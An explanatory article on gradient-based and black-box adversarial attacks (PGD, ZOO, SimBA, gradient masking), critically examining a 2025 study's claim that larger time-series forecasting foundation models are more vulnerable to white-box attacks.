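# Model size and vulnerability to gradient-based and black-box attacks

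## What are gradient-based and black-box attacks?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate, usually small change to the model's input that makes the output wrong. For example, an attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing the pixels by amounts that no person would notice, or make a forecasting model predict a fall instead of a rise by slightly changing a few readings in a record of electricity demand. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates early demonstrations, on spam filters, to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an efficient way to produce such inputs for neural networks.

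How much harm an attacker can do depends partly on their access to the model. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and can calculate how each number in the input affects the error. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model, for example through an online service, and has to find these effects by trial. Whether larger models are easier to attack may depend on the type of attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, reported such a difference for large pretrained forecasting models.

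### Perturbations and budgets

An attacker adds a change δ, called the adversarial perturbation, to the original input x, so that the model receives x + δ. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier's new answer would be correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts an attacked input as valid only if its distance from the original is at most ε, a small number called the perturbation budget.

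Researchers usually measure the distance with a norm, and the choice of norm matters. Suppose a model forecasts from four readings, 10, 12, 11 and 13, and an attacker adds δ = (0, 0, 0.3, −0.4). The ℓ₀ norm counts the entries that changed, which gives 2. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.4. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 permits this perturbation, and would equally permit moving all four readings by 0.4. An ℓ₀ budget of 1 forbids it, however tiny the changes. So a budget of "0.4" means little until one knows the norm and the scale of the data. (Forecasting invites a combined budget, and Zhang and colleagues cap both the share of time steps that the attacker may touch and the size of each change.)

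Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets poorly match real threats, since a real attacker may not care whether the change is small. They defend using them, arguing that they make robustness well defined and that a model that fails within a norm budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

An attacker may want any wrong output (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Attacks on classifiers are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Forecasts are not simply right or wrong, so attacks on forecasting models have to be measured by how much they increase the error.

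### Attacks that use the gradient

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. Training adjusts those weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. To choose the direction, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each input entry, how fast the loss would rise if that entry increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient at once.

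The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised. One step is

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · sign( ∇L(x + δₖ, y) ) )

where L is the loss, y the correct answer, α the step size and Π the projection back onto the budget. Take the four readings again, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 and a step size of 0.3. Suppose the perturbation so far is (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and the gradient at that point comes out as (2.1, −0.02, −0.7, 0.4). The attacker keeps only the signs, (+1, −1, −1, +1), and moves each entry by 0.3 in the direction of its sign, which gives (0.6, −0.6, 0, 0.6). Three entries now exceed the budget. Projection pulls each of them back to the nearest permitted value, leaving (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0.4). The attacker then computes a fresh gradient at the new point and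 repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

Because the attack keeps only the sign of the gradient, it changes the second reading as much as the first, even though the second affects the loss a hundred times less. This doesn't weaken the attack, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each reading separately, so changing the second leaves just as much room to change the first. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes only one such step from the original input. It is an older and weaker attack, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it alone.

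PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this on two small image datasets by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their results are good evidence for the small networks they used, but weaker evidence for a model with billions of parameters.

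The same paper set out what has become the main defence, adversarial training. Ordinary training picks weights that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training picks weights that minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over the weights: average over the data of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

In practice, the developer runs PGD against the model during training and trains it on the resulting inputs. An undefended model has not been trained on such inputs.

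### Attacks that use only outputs

A black-box attacker has no access to the weights, and so cannot run backpropagation through the model. One way round this is to estimate the gradient from outputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, whose title abbreviates Zeroth Order Optimization, used the definition of a derivative almost directly. To find the slope for input entry i, the attacker raises that entry by a tiny amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

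gᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. If the loss is 1.00002 with the entry raised and 0.99998 with it lowered, the estimated slope is 0.00004 / 0.0002 = 0.2. Because each slope takes two queries, ZOO doesn't estimate the complete gradient before changing the input. It picks an entry at random, estimates its slope, moves that entry, and picks another. Chen and colleagues' implementation handled 128 entries at a time. The original version sets no hard limit on the size of the perturbation. It searches for an input that fools the model while penalising the perturbation's squared size, so it closely copies a well-known white-box attack but uses estimated slopes instead of exact ones.

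*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduces SimBA, the Simple Black-box Attack, which uses no gradients. The attacker starts with a set of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. Each direction is one colour of one pixel in the simplest version, and a smooth wave across the whole image in another. The attacker picks a direction at random, takes a small step along it, and keeps the step if the loss rises. Otherwise, the attacker tries the opposite step, and drops the direction if that doesn't raise the loss either. No direction is used twice. Because many first tries succeed, an update took 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

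Because the directions are perpendicular, the ℓ₂ norm of the perturbation after T steps of size α is at most α√T, by Pythagoras' theorem. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 100 accepted steps produce a perturbation of length 2.

Guo and colleagues argue that random directions can work if the boundary between two labels lies close to the input, because the attacker then doesn't need to choose the route to it carefully. In their experiment on one image with ResNet-50, a common image classifier, a step forwards or backwards reduced the model's confidence in the correct label for 73% of single-pixel directions and 98% of smooth-wave directions.

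ZOO and SimBA are score-based query attacks, in which the model returns confidence values along with its answer. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label. Most small changes to the input leave the label the same, so most queries give the attacker little information. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands. A forecasting model returns numbers rather than labels, which gives an attacker graded feedback much as confidence scores do.

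Transfer attacks need no queries. The attacker builds adversarial inputs on a different model, the surrogate, and submits them to the target in the hope that they work there too. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, treats transfer as a third category of black-box attack, alongside score-based and decision-based attacks. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) notes that success depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target. The attacker normally runs a white-box method such as PGD on the surrogate, so the attack uses the surrogate's gradients rather than the target's. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) also describes a mixed form, in which the attacker queries the target to label a set of training data and then trains a surrogate on those labels.

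A query-based attacker is limited by both a perturbation budget and a query budget, which caps the number of calls to the model. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale. As the number of permitted queries grows without limit, the attacker learns the model's behaviour completely and in effect has white-box access. On this view, "black-box" covers a wide range of conditions, and a result obtained with 500 queries may not hold with 50,000.

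Some papers use the term "black-box attack" more broadly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers under six categories of black-box attack, including random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, and a standard set of image corruptions. The label is correct in that nobody needs a model's weights to change a photograph's colours. But nobody searched for the changes that would most harm a given model, and these changes had no size limit. Such tests measure how well a model copes with unusual inputs, which can differ a great deal from how well it withstands an attacker who searches for its failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an attacker who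 looks for it may find it quickly.

### When gradients mislead

An attacker who has a model's weights can also run any black-box attack on it, such as SimBA, by ignoring the gradients. The best white-box attack is therefore always at least as strong as the best black-box attack under the same perturbation budget, provided that the white-box attacker tries both kinds. There is good evidence to expect that PGD, a white-box attack, will beat SimBA, but this is not guaranteed.

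When a gradient-based attack fails even though harmful perturbations exist within the budget, the most likely cause is gradient masking, which means the model's gradients are too uninformative to guide the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified several causes of masking. A model may contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may include randomness, so that the gradient changes from one calculation to the next. Or the computation may be so deep that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing, or explodes, on its way back to the input. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all supposedly secure against white-box attackers, and found that seven relied on masking. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

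Athalye and colleagues point out that a network's design can cause masking by accident. They list symptoms to check for, including a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, random sampling that finds adversarial inputs where PGD found none, and a success rate that does not change when the perturbation budget grows. Masking can also hamper score-based queries, for instance if the model rounds its confidence values so coarsely that small steps produce no visible change.

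If PGD does less damage to one of two models of different sizes, that model may be more robust, or its gradients may just be less useful to the attack. Running a strong black-box attack on both models is one way to tell.

### What "larger" means

The size of a model is its parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts. Developers can raise that count by making each layer wider, stacking more layers, or adding experts, which are parallel sub-networks of which a gate selects a few for each input. These changes affect attacks differently, so two models of equal size can be quite different targets. Extra depth lengthens the path that a gradient travels. Extra experts may multiply the parameter count while leaving the amount of computation per input almost unchanged, and the gate adds a selection step that gradients may not pass through well.

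Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways. Across the 36 classifiers of Zimmerli and colleagues, model size and training-set size had a correlation of 0.59. The extremes were ResNet-50, with 25.6 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, and PaliGemma, with 2.9 billion parameters and about 22 billion images. If the two differ in robustness, nobody can tell from that comparison whether parameters, data or design made the difference.

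Comparing models within one family, meaning models of several sizes released under one name with a shared design, removes some of the differences other than size. The DINOv2 family of image models runs from 22.8 million to 1.14 billion parameters, and Zimmerli and colleagues list the same collection of 142 million training images for all four sizes. Models that share a name can still differ in training data. The CLIP models they list with an identical 427.6 million parameters were trained on anywhere from 400 million to 2.5 billion images.

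Zhang and colleagues make two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that larger models generally suffer more from gradient-based attacks at the same perturbation budget when the attacker has the weights. Testing this requires models that differ in little besides size, and some assurance that gradient masking does not protect the smaller ones. The second is that size makes no consistent difference when the attacker can only query the model. Testing this also requires an equal query budget. The second claim is harder to establish, because an attack too weak to do much harm to any model will also show no difference between large and small ones.

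## What did the 2025 study of forecasting models find?

Zhang and colleagues studied time-series foundation models. Developers train such a model once, on a large mixture of time series, and it can then forecast new series without further training. For example, a retailer can give it sales records and get a forecast, but anyone who can alter those records before they reach the model can alter the forecast. Earlier attacks on forecasters had mostly targeted small models or narrow settings, although *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* describes black-box attacks on language models used as forecasters.

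The study, posted in May 2025, attacked six pretrained models under the same rules. It mostly compares models of different designs, and compares sizes only in one paragraph of the results and a short appendix.

### Models, data and budgets

The six models were TimesFM from Google, Moirai from Salesforce, Chronos from Amazon, TimeMoE (a mixture-of-experts model), UniTS (trained on several tasks at once) and TabPFN-TS (a tabular-data model adapted to forecasting). Zhang and colleagues used the released weights unchanged. They took eight datasets from GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, covering road traffic, web operations, electricity use, electrical transformers, sales, weather, solar power and births. In the main experiments, each model received 128 past readings and forecast the next 8 to 48.

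The perturbation budget capped r, the share of readings the attacker could change, and ε, the size of each change. With r = 0.25, for example, the attacker could change 32 of the 128 readings, by default the most recent. The main experiments set r and ε to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 16 combinations.

Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input to make it comparable between series. This is an odd choice, because variance is in squared units. If a series has a standard deviation of 2, its variance is 4, and an ε of 0.5 permits a change of 2, or one standard deviation. If the same series is recorded in units ten times smaller, the standard deviation becomes 20, the variance 400 and the permitted change 200, or ten standard deviations. Rescaling each series to a variance of 1 first removes the problem, and ε = 0.5 then means half a standard deviation per reading. Even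 that is a visible change when the attacker applies it to all 128 readings. But the same limit applied to every model on the same series, so the scaling shouldn't favour large models over small ones.

The researchers ran PGD, a white-box attack, for 300 steps. They also ran two black-box attacks: ZOO, limited to 500 queries, and SimBA, whose number of tries varied with the budget and the set of directions. They tested SimBA with three sets of directions: single readings, smooth waves across the whole input, and wavelets, which are short patterns confined to one stretch of the series. Wavelets did the most damage of the three, and ZOO did less damage than SimBA.

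A real attacker doesn't know the true future values, so the attacks pushed the model's forecast as far as possible from its forecast on the clean input.

### How the study measures damage

Zhang and colleagues score an attack by how much it increases the forecast error relative to the error before the attack. They call this the Relative Error Deviation, or RED:

RED = (error after the attack − error before) / (error before + a tiny constant)

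The constant only prevents division by zero. The main error measure is the normalised mean absolute error, which adds up the sizes of the misses and divides by the total size of the true values. On the electricity data, PGD raised TimesFM's error from roughly 0.27 to roughly 7.63, which gives a RED of 7.36 / 0.27, or about 27. After the attack, the misses added up to more than seven times the electricity actually used. A RED of 0 means the attack had no effect, and a RED of 1 means the error doubled.

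The paper defines error inconsistently. Its pseudocode measures the distance from the model's own clean forecast, while its section on accuracy measures uses the distance from the actual outcome. With the pseudocode's definition, the error before an untargeted attack would always be zero and RED could never be negative, yet one reported value is −0.01. The scores must therefore use the distance from the actual outcome. That distance can shrink slightly under attack, because pushing a forecast away from its original position can occasionally move it closer to the outcome.

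RED can overstate the damage to an accurate model, which matters when comparing sizes. If a small model has a clean error of 0.40, a larger one has 0.20, and an attack adds 0.40 to each, the larger model ends up with the lower error (0.60 against 0.80) but the higher RED (2 against 1). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add curves of absolute error to correct for it, but those curves compare the six models under SimBA, not the sizes within a family.

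### Results by model

The table below summarises the main results for untargeted attacks. Each dataset's result is averaged over the 16 budgets. Each range covers these averages for the eight datasets, and each mean is their simple average.

| Model and version | RED under PGD | Mean | RED under SimBA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, 200M parameters | 14.59 to 48.79 | 33.1 | 0.96 to 3.99 | 2.2 |
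| TimeMoE, 50M | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.37 to 1.60 | 0.8 |
| UniTS, x128 | 0.06 to 1.46 | 0.5 | −0.01 to 0.23 | 0.1 |
| Moirai, 91.4M | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.9 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.4 |
| Chronos, 46M | no PGD attack | – | 0.05 to 1.11 | 0.4 |
| TabPFN-TS, 11M | no PGD attack | – | 0.52 to 2.50 | 1.4 |

TimesFM is far more vulnerable to PGD than the other models. Its lowest RED score, 14.59, is about nine times the highest score of any other model. Differences in clean error don't explain this gap. UniTS had almost the same clean error as TimesFM on most datasets, and at most about a sixth higher on the rest, yet its mean RED under PGD was 0.5, compared with 33.1 for TimesFM.

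These rows can't show whether size affects vulnerability, because the models also differ in design and training. Three of the models that PGD could attack have stated parameter counts, and their mean RED rises with size: 0.3 at 50 million, 0.9 at 91 million and 33.1 at 200 million. But TimesFM and Moirai group neighbouring readings into patches before processing them, while TimeMoE handles each reading separately. TimesFM forecasts a single value for each future step and builds its forecast piece by piece, while Moirai forecasts a range of possible values and produces all the steps at once. The three also trained with different losses. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The SimBA column doesn't repeat the pattern either, since TabPFN-TS is the smallest model with a stated parameter count and has the second-highest mean.

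PGD did less damage than SimBA to TimeMoE on all eight datasets, which is a symptom of gradient masking. TimeMoE's PGD scores therefore understate how vulnerable it is. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gate that selects experts disrupts the gradients. SimBA also did more damage than PGD to Moirai on one dataset, the web operations data.

Zhang and colleagues reported no PGD scores for Chronos and TabPFN-TS because they judged standard gradient-based attacks impractical on these two models. Both models sort readings into a fixed set of bins, and a tiny change usually leaves a reading in the same bin, so the gradient carries no useful information. The models could still be vulnerable to an attacker with the weights, since Athalye and colleagues had earlier adapted their attacks to break image defences that relied on similar steps.

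Pretrained forecasters also perform badly when their input is corrupted without an attack. *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark of 21 forecasters, applies structural faults to the input, for example by disrupting its periodicity or how several series move together. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the most accurate models on clean data but had the three highest absolute and relative errors on faulty data. The benchmark compares pretrained models with specialised ones, so it doesn't directly test the effect of size. The three models' error ratios, 555, 512 and 366, were closer together than in the 2025 study, so the extreme fragility of TimesFM in that study seems to be specific to gradient-based attacks.

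### Results by size

To compare sizes, Zhang and colleagues fixed the budget at ε = 0.5 and let the attacker change every reading. The models in the study come in these sizes:

| Family | Sizes | Largest divided by smallest | PGD possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 200M, 500M | 2.5 | yes |
| TimeMoE | 50M, 200M | 4 | yes |
| UniTS | x32, x128 | no parameter counts given | yes |
| Moirai | 13.8M, 91.4M, 311M | 23 | yes |
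| Chronos | 8M, 20M, 46M, 200M, 710M | 89 | no |
| TabPFN-TS | 11M | one size only | no |

*Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (2025), a study of how to choose among forecasting models, lists matching sizes for TimesFM and TimeMoE and for the smaller versions of Moirai and Chronos.

Zhang and colleagues report "a clear trend" under PGD, with larger models generally more susceptible. They suggest that extra capacity gives an attacker more directions to exploit. They name one exception, TimesFM, whose 200M version was more vulnerable than its 500M version, and attribute this to the larger model forecasting poorly on clean data. Under SimBA, they found no clear correlation between size and vulnerability. The paper presents both comparisons as charts and gives no values in the text, so readers can't tell how large the effect was.

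Poor clean forecasts can explain the TimesFM exception only because RED is measured relative to the clean error. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why RED falls when models forecast further ahead, where the clean forecasts were already poor. If this effect produced the TimesFM exception, it could also account for part of the trend, because larger models in other families may have scored worse simply because their clean forecasts were better. Comparing the absolute errors of each model size before and after the attack would show whether it did.

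### How much four families can show

The PGD comparison could include only four model families. Moirai has three sizes, and the others have two each. TimesFM is the only exception to the trend, so it presumably comes from rises in TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai.

If size had no effect, each family would be as likely to show a rise as a fall, and the four families would have 16 equally likely patterns. Four of these contain exactly three rises and one contains four, so at least three families would show a rise about 31% of the time, which is much too often to rule out chance.

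The evidence is a little stronger if Moirai's vulnerability rose steadily through all three of its sizes. Three models can fall into six orders, only one of which is a steady rise, so chance would produce this one time in six rather than one time in two. The probability of getting at least three rises among the four families by chance then drops to 3 in 16, or about 19%, which is still weak evidence. Averaging over many datasets makes each comparison more precise, but it doesn't add families, and each size is a single released model. Training the same model again from a different random start might have changed its vulnerability.

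One of the three apparent rises is also hard to interpret, because gradient masking may have lowered the smaller TimeMoE's score. Without TimeMoE, scores rise in two families and fall in one.

The researchers ran no gradient-based attack on Chronos, which would have been the best test of the trend because its five sizes span by far the widest range, from 8 million to 710 million parameters. Without it, the largest model in the PGD comparison has 500 million parameters and belongs to the family that showed the opposite trend.

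The black-box finding is no more certain. "No consistent effect" could mean that size made no difference, or that it raised vulnerability in some families and lowered it in others. With only four families, even a real tendency would often look inconsistent. If larger models were more vulnerable in three-quarters of all families, there would be a 68% chance that at least one of the four would break the pattern. UniTS provides especially little evidence because SimBA barely affected its x128 version (mean RED of 0.1), which leaves hardly any damage to compare between sizes.

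The contrast between the two kinds of attack may therefore be smaller than it sounds. A single family separates three rises out of four, which counts as a trend, from two out of four, which would count as no consistent effect. A convincing test would measure how much the effect of size changes within each family when the attacker loses access to the gradients, across many more families.

### The earlier work that the study cites

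Zhang and colleagues describe the rise under PGD as consistent with prior findings, and cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). That paper argues that adversarial examples exist because images contain patterns that help distinguish classes but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any helpful pattern, so the model comes to depend on these fragile ones.

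In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each so that a standard classifier misclassified it as the next class in the list, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, every label in the new dataset looked wrong. A new classifier trained on this dataset still labelled 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

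Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept mainly the patterns used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that withstood small perturbations on 48% of test images, compared with 4% for a classifier trained on the original photographs. Because the training method was the same, they conclude that vulnerability comes largely from the data and not from a specific class of model.

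None of these findings concern model size. One experiment compares five architectures by measuring how often attacks built on one model transfer to another, and relates this to how well each architecture learns the fragile patterns, but it does not compare models by parameter count. The idea that larger models learn more of these patterns, and so give an attacker more to exploit, would be a new hypothesis, and the citation adds no independent evidence for it.

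### The December 2025 revision

Zhang and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025. The new abstract lists three patterns of vulnerability: readings close to the forecast matter most, longer inputs make models more susceptible, and attacks built on one model transfer poorly to others. Neither this abstract nor the one in the May version mentions size, so the omission is not a sign that they withdrew the finding.

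The May version already contained evidence for two of the three patterns. To find the sensitive readings, the researchers computed the gradient for every reading and recorded the 25 with the largest values. These clustered near the end of the input, just before the forecast begins. To test longer inputs, they let PGD change half of the readings at each length. The forecast error grew more than sevenfold when they extended the input from 128 readings to 512, but this also raised the number of readings PGD could change from 64 to 256.

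The effect of longer inputs doesn't hold for every forecaster. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tested several gradient-based attacks on SegRNN, a recurrent forecasting network, and all of them became less effective as the input grew. The paper attributes this to the extra context making forecasts more stable. Because the input-length pattern found in a handful of pretrained models reversed in a different kind of model, the size trend may not generalize either.

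The revised abstract also states that small perturbations can "reliably steer forecasts" towards results the attacker has chosen, such as a reversed trend. The May results support this only for some models. For such attacks, RED measures how much closer the forecast moved to the attacker's target. A score of 1 means that the forecast matched the target, and a negative score means that it moved further away. When the target changed the whole forecast, such as by flipping it or adding a steady drift, PGD scored between 0.58 and 0.80 on TimesFM and between 0.32 and 0.64 on Moirai. Attacks failed for three of these five targets on UniTS and for two on TimeMoE. Attacks meant to shift only one part of the forecast did worse, with scores as low as −6.16 on UniTS.

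The main addition is a defence, which the May version had left to future work. Zhang and colleagues trained pretrained forecasters further on attacked inputs. This method, called adversarial fine-tuning, is a variant of adversarial training that needs less compute. They report substantial gains in robustness for little compute, even when the extra training data came from a different domain than the series being forecast. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Toward Generalizable and Trustworthy Foundation Models for Time-Series Analysis* (2026), also reports defences that carry over to series the model has never seen.

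## Why can the smaller model in a family be the weaker one?

TimesFM is the one exception to the trend that Zhang and colleagues reported under PGD, because its 200M version is more vulnerable than its 500M version. They give a reason only in the appendix, where they say that the larger model forecasts poorly on clean data.

The paper doesn't report clean errors for the 500M version, so readers can't check this directly. But the 200M version's results indicate how poor the larger model's forecasts would have to be.

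### Could poor clean forecasts explain it?

The appendix's explanation works only if the two size charts plot RED, which is relative to the clean error. Neither chart's caption names a metric, and the chart beside one of them plots plain forecast error. If the size charts also plotted plain error, poor clean forecasts would make the 500M version look worse. The appendix's use of this explanation suggests that the charts plot RED.

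RED can overstate the damage to an accurate model enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose an attack raises a small model's error from 0.10 to 0.40 and a large model's error from 0.05 to 0.25. The small model has a RED of 3 and the large one a RED of 4, so the large model ranks as more vulnerable, although the attack added less error to it (0.20 against 0.30) and it still forecasts better under attack. The same reversal would occur if the large model's error under attack were anywhere between 0.20 and 0.35.

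The study's solar results include such a case. Under SimBA, TimesFM had a RED of 3.03 and TabPFN-TS had a RED of 1.64. Their clean errors were 0.36 and 0.92, so their errors under attack were roughly 1.45 and 2.43. TimesFM looks almost twice as vulnerable by RED, but it forecast much better under attack, and the attack added less error to it.

The same arithmetic limits how much the appendix's explanation can account for. On the electricity data, PGD raised the 200M version's error from 0.27 to roughly 7.63, a RED of about 27. If the 500M version had the same error under attack, its clean error would have to be about 0.52 for its RED to be half as large. The worst of the six models in the main experiments had a clean error of 0.34 on these data, which would lower the RED only to about 21. These figures average over 16 budgets, while the size comparison used a single budget, so they are only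 a rough guide. Still, poor clean forecasts by the 500M version could plausibly explain a modest gap between the two versions, but they could explain a large gap only if it forecast far worse than every model in the main experiments.

### What else changed between the two versions?

The two versions of TimesFM are successive releases, and Google changed several things between them. Most of the details below come from Google Research's *TimesFM* model cards for the 200M and 500M versions. The entry on the 200M version's positional embeddings comes from Zhang and colleagues' list of model features.

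| | 200M version (TimesFM 1.0) | 500M version (TimesFM 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 20 | 50 |
| Width of each layer | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Longest input | 512 readings | 2,048 readings |
| Positional embeddings | yes | no |
| Pretraining data | original collection | original collection plus 20 datasets |

The larger version has 2.5 times as many parameters because it has 2.5 times as many layers of the same width. Extra depth can make gradients less useful, which weakens PGD without making the model any safer. Gradients do seem useful against TimesFM in general. PGD did about fifteen times as much damage as SimBA to the 200M version. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on energy forecasts, also found that PGD was stronger against TimesFM than the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method, as one would expect if the gradients are informative. To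 tell whether depth weakens PGD here, we would need to know whether its lead over SimBA is as large on the 50-layer version.

The change in input length could support the appendix's explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave both versions 128 readings, which is a quarter of the longest input for the 200M version but only a sixteenth for the 500M version. Both versions group readings into patches of 32, so each received four patches. A model trained on inputs of up to 2,048 readings might well do poorly with so few. But the 20 extra datasets include data on solar power, household electricity use, traffic and weather. The study's test data come from several of the same fields, so the extra training ought to have improved the 500M version's clean forecasts.

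The missing positional embeddings could also matter. They encode where each patch sits in the input, and without them a forecast may depend differently on the most recent readings, which are usually the most sensitive to attack.

A later release could help separate some of these effects. In September 2025, Google Research's *TimesFM* project page announced TimesFM 2.5, which went back to 200 million parameters and raised the longest input to about 16,000 readings. Researchers could attack it alongside TimesFM 1.0, which has the same number of parameters. If their results differed as much as those of the 200M and 500M versions did, size would not be needed to explain the exception. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* describes a still newer model that can draw on several related series at once, which adds another difference between releases.

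### How could expert routing distort the comparison?

PGD probably missed some of the weaknesses in the 50M version of TimeMoE, because SimBA did more damage to it on every dataset (mean REDs of about 0.77 for SimBA and 0.31 for PGD). The ratio between the two scores was largest on the weather data, where SimBA scored 0.41 and PGD 0.04. Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer TimeMoE's forecasts towards nine targets, and SimBA did better than PGD on all of them. Five of those targets changed the whole forecast. SimBA moved the forecast closer to the target on all five, while PGD left it further away than before the attack on two.

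Gradient masking by the gate is a likely cause. The gate picks a few experts for each reading, and the gradient describes how the loss changes while those experts stay in use. If a slightly larger change to the reading makes the gate switch to other experts, the output can jump, and the gradient doesn't reflect that jump. SimBA can detect it because the attack applies the change and checks the model's actual output.

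A simpler possible explanation is that PGD may have passed through a harmful perturbation and finished on a weaker one. SimBA accepts only steps that raise the attacker's objective, but the PGD update that Zhang and colleagues print has no rule for keeping the best perturbation found so far. Rerunning PGD with smaller steps and keeping the best result would show how much of the gap is due to this.

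Zhang and colleagues say their suspicion about the gate is consistent with earlier work, citing *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022). That paper found mixtures of experts more robust to gradient-based attacks, but gives different reasons.

Puigcerver and colleagues compared dense image classifiers, which send every input through the same layers, with a mixture of experts. Their basic dense model had 102 million parameters. The mixture had 981 million, but its gates activated only 2 of 32 experts at a time, so it used about 131 million for any one part of an image. They pretrained both models on the same private image collection and fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a standard benchmark. Under 40 steps of PGD, the mixture made fewer errors than the basic dense model across a wide range of ℓ∞ budgets. It also made fewer errors on clean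 images, 17.8% against 19.3%, so part of its advantage existed before the attack. A dense model with 194 million parameters roughly matched the mixture but needed about 44% more computation per image.

The attacks often made the gates switch experts. AutoPGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, changed up to about half of the expert choices in one layer, but the mixture kept its advantage. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts give similar outputs for inputs near a switching point, so a switch does little harm. In their theory, a switch would be harmful when the gate is evenly divided between two experts whose outputs differ.

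Their second reason concerns the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. For simple linear experts, they prove that a mixture can have a constant smaller by a factor of √E, where E is the number of experts, so four experts would halve it. This result requires the data to fall into E groups in perpendicular directions, with one expert for each group.

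With other data, a mixture can be more sensitive than a single model. Suppose the correct output is 2 for inputs of both 1 and −1, and a model can only multiply its input by a weight. A single model does best with a weight of 0, so changing the input doesn't change its output. Two experts, each trained on one of the points, learn weights of 2 and −2. They fit both points perfectly, but changing the input changes their outputs.

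Neither reason involves disrupted gradients. Puigcerver and colleagues didn't run a black-box attack, however, so masking could have contributed to their mixture's good results without their noticing. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives some evidence that a gate doesn't always protect the experts behind it. In image classifiers with four experts, attacks pushed the experts' accuracy below 4% on one dataset and below 30% on another, while the gate was much more robust. The paper attributes the difference to the experts' greater complexity. But a gate and an expert do different jobs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

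Puigcerver and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of size. They trained mixtures with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 experts on the same data with the same recipe. The parameter count rose from 131 million to 981 million, while the computation per image barely changed. On the pretraining images, robustness to PGD improved with the number of experts up to 16, then levelled off. Some of this improvement may reflect better precision on clean images, which rose from 40.5% with two experts to 43.6% with 16. On ImageNet, all the mixtures with more than two experts did about equally well under attack. Neither result resembles the trend that Zhang and colleagues reported for forecasters.

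Masking could create a false size trend. Suppose the worst perturbation within the budget would give both sizes of a model a RED of 1. If PGD achieves 30% of that damage on the smaller model and 60% on the larger one, the measured REDs are 0.3 and 0.6, and the larger model looks twice as vulnerable. Masking could also hide a real trend. If the worst possible REDs are 1 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger, but PGD achieves 60% of the damage on the smaller model and 30% on the larger, both measured REDs are 0.6.

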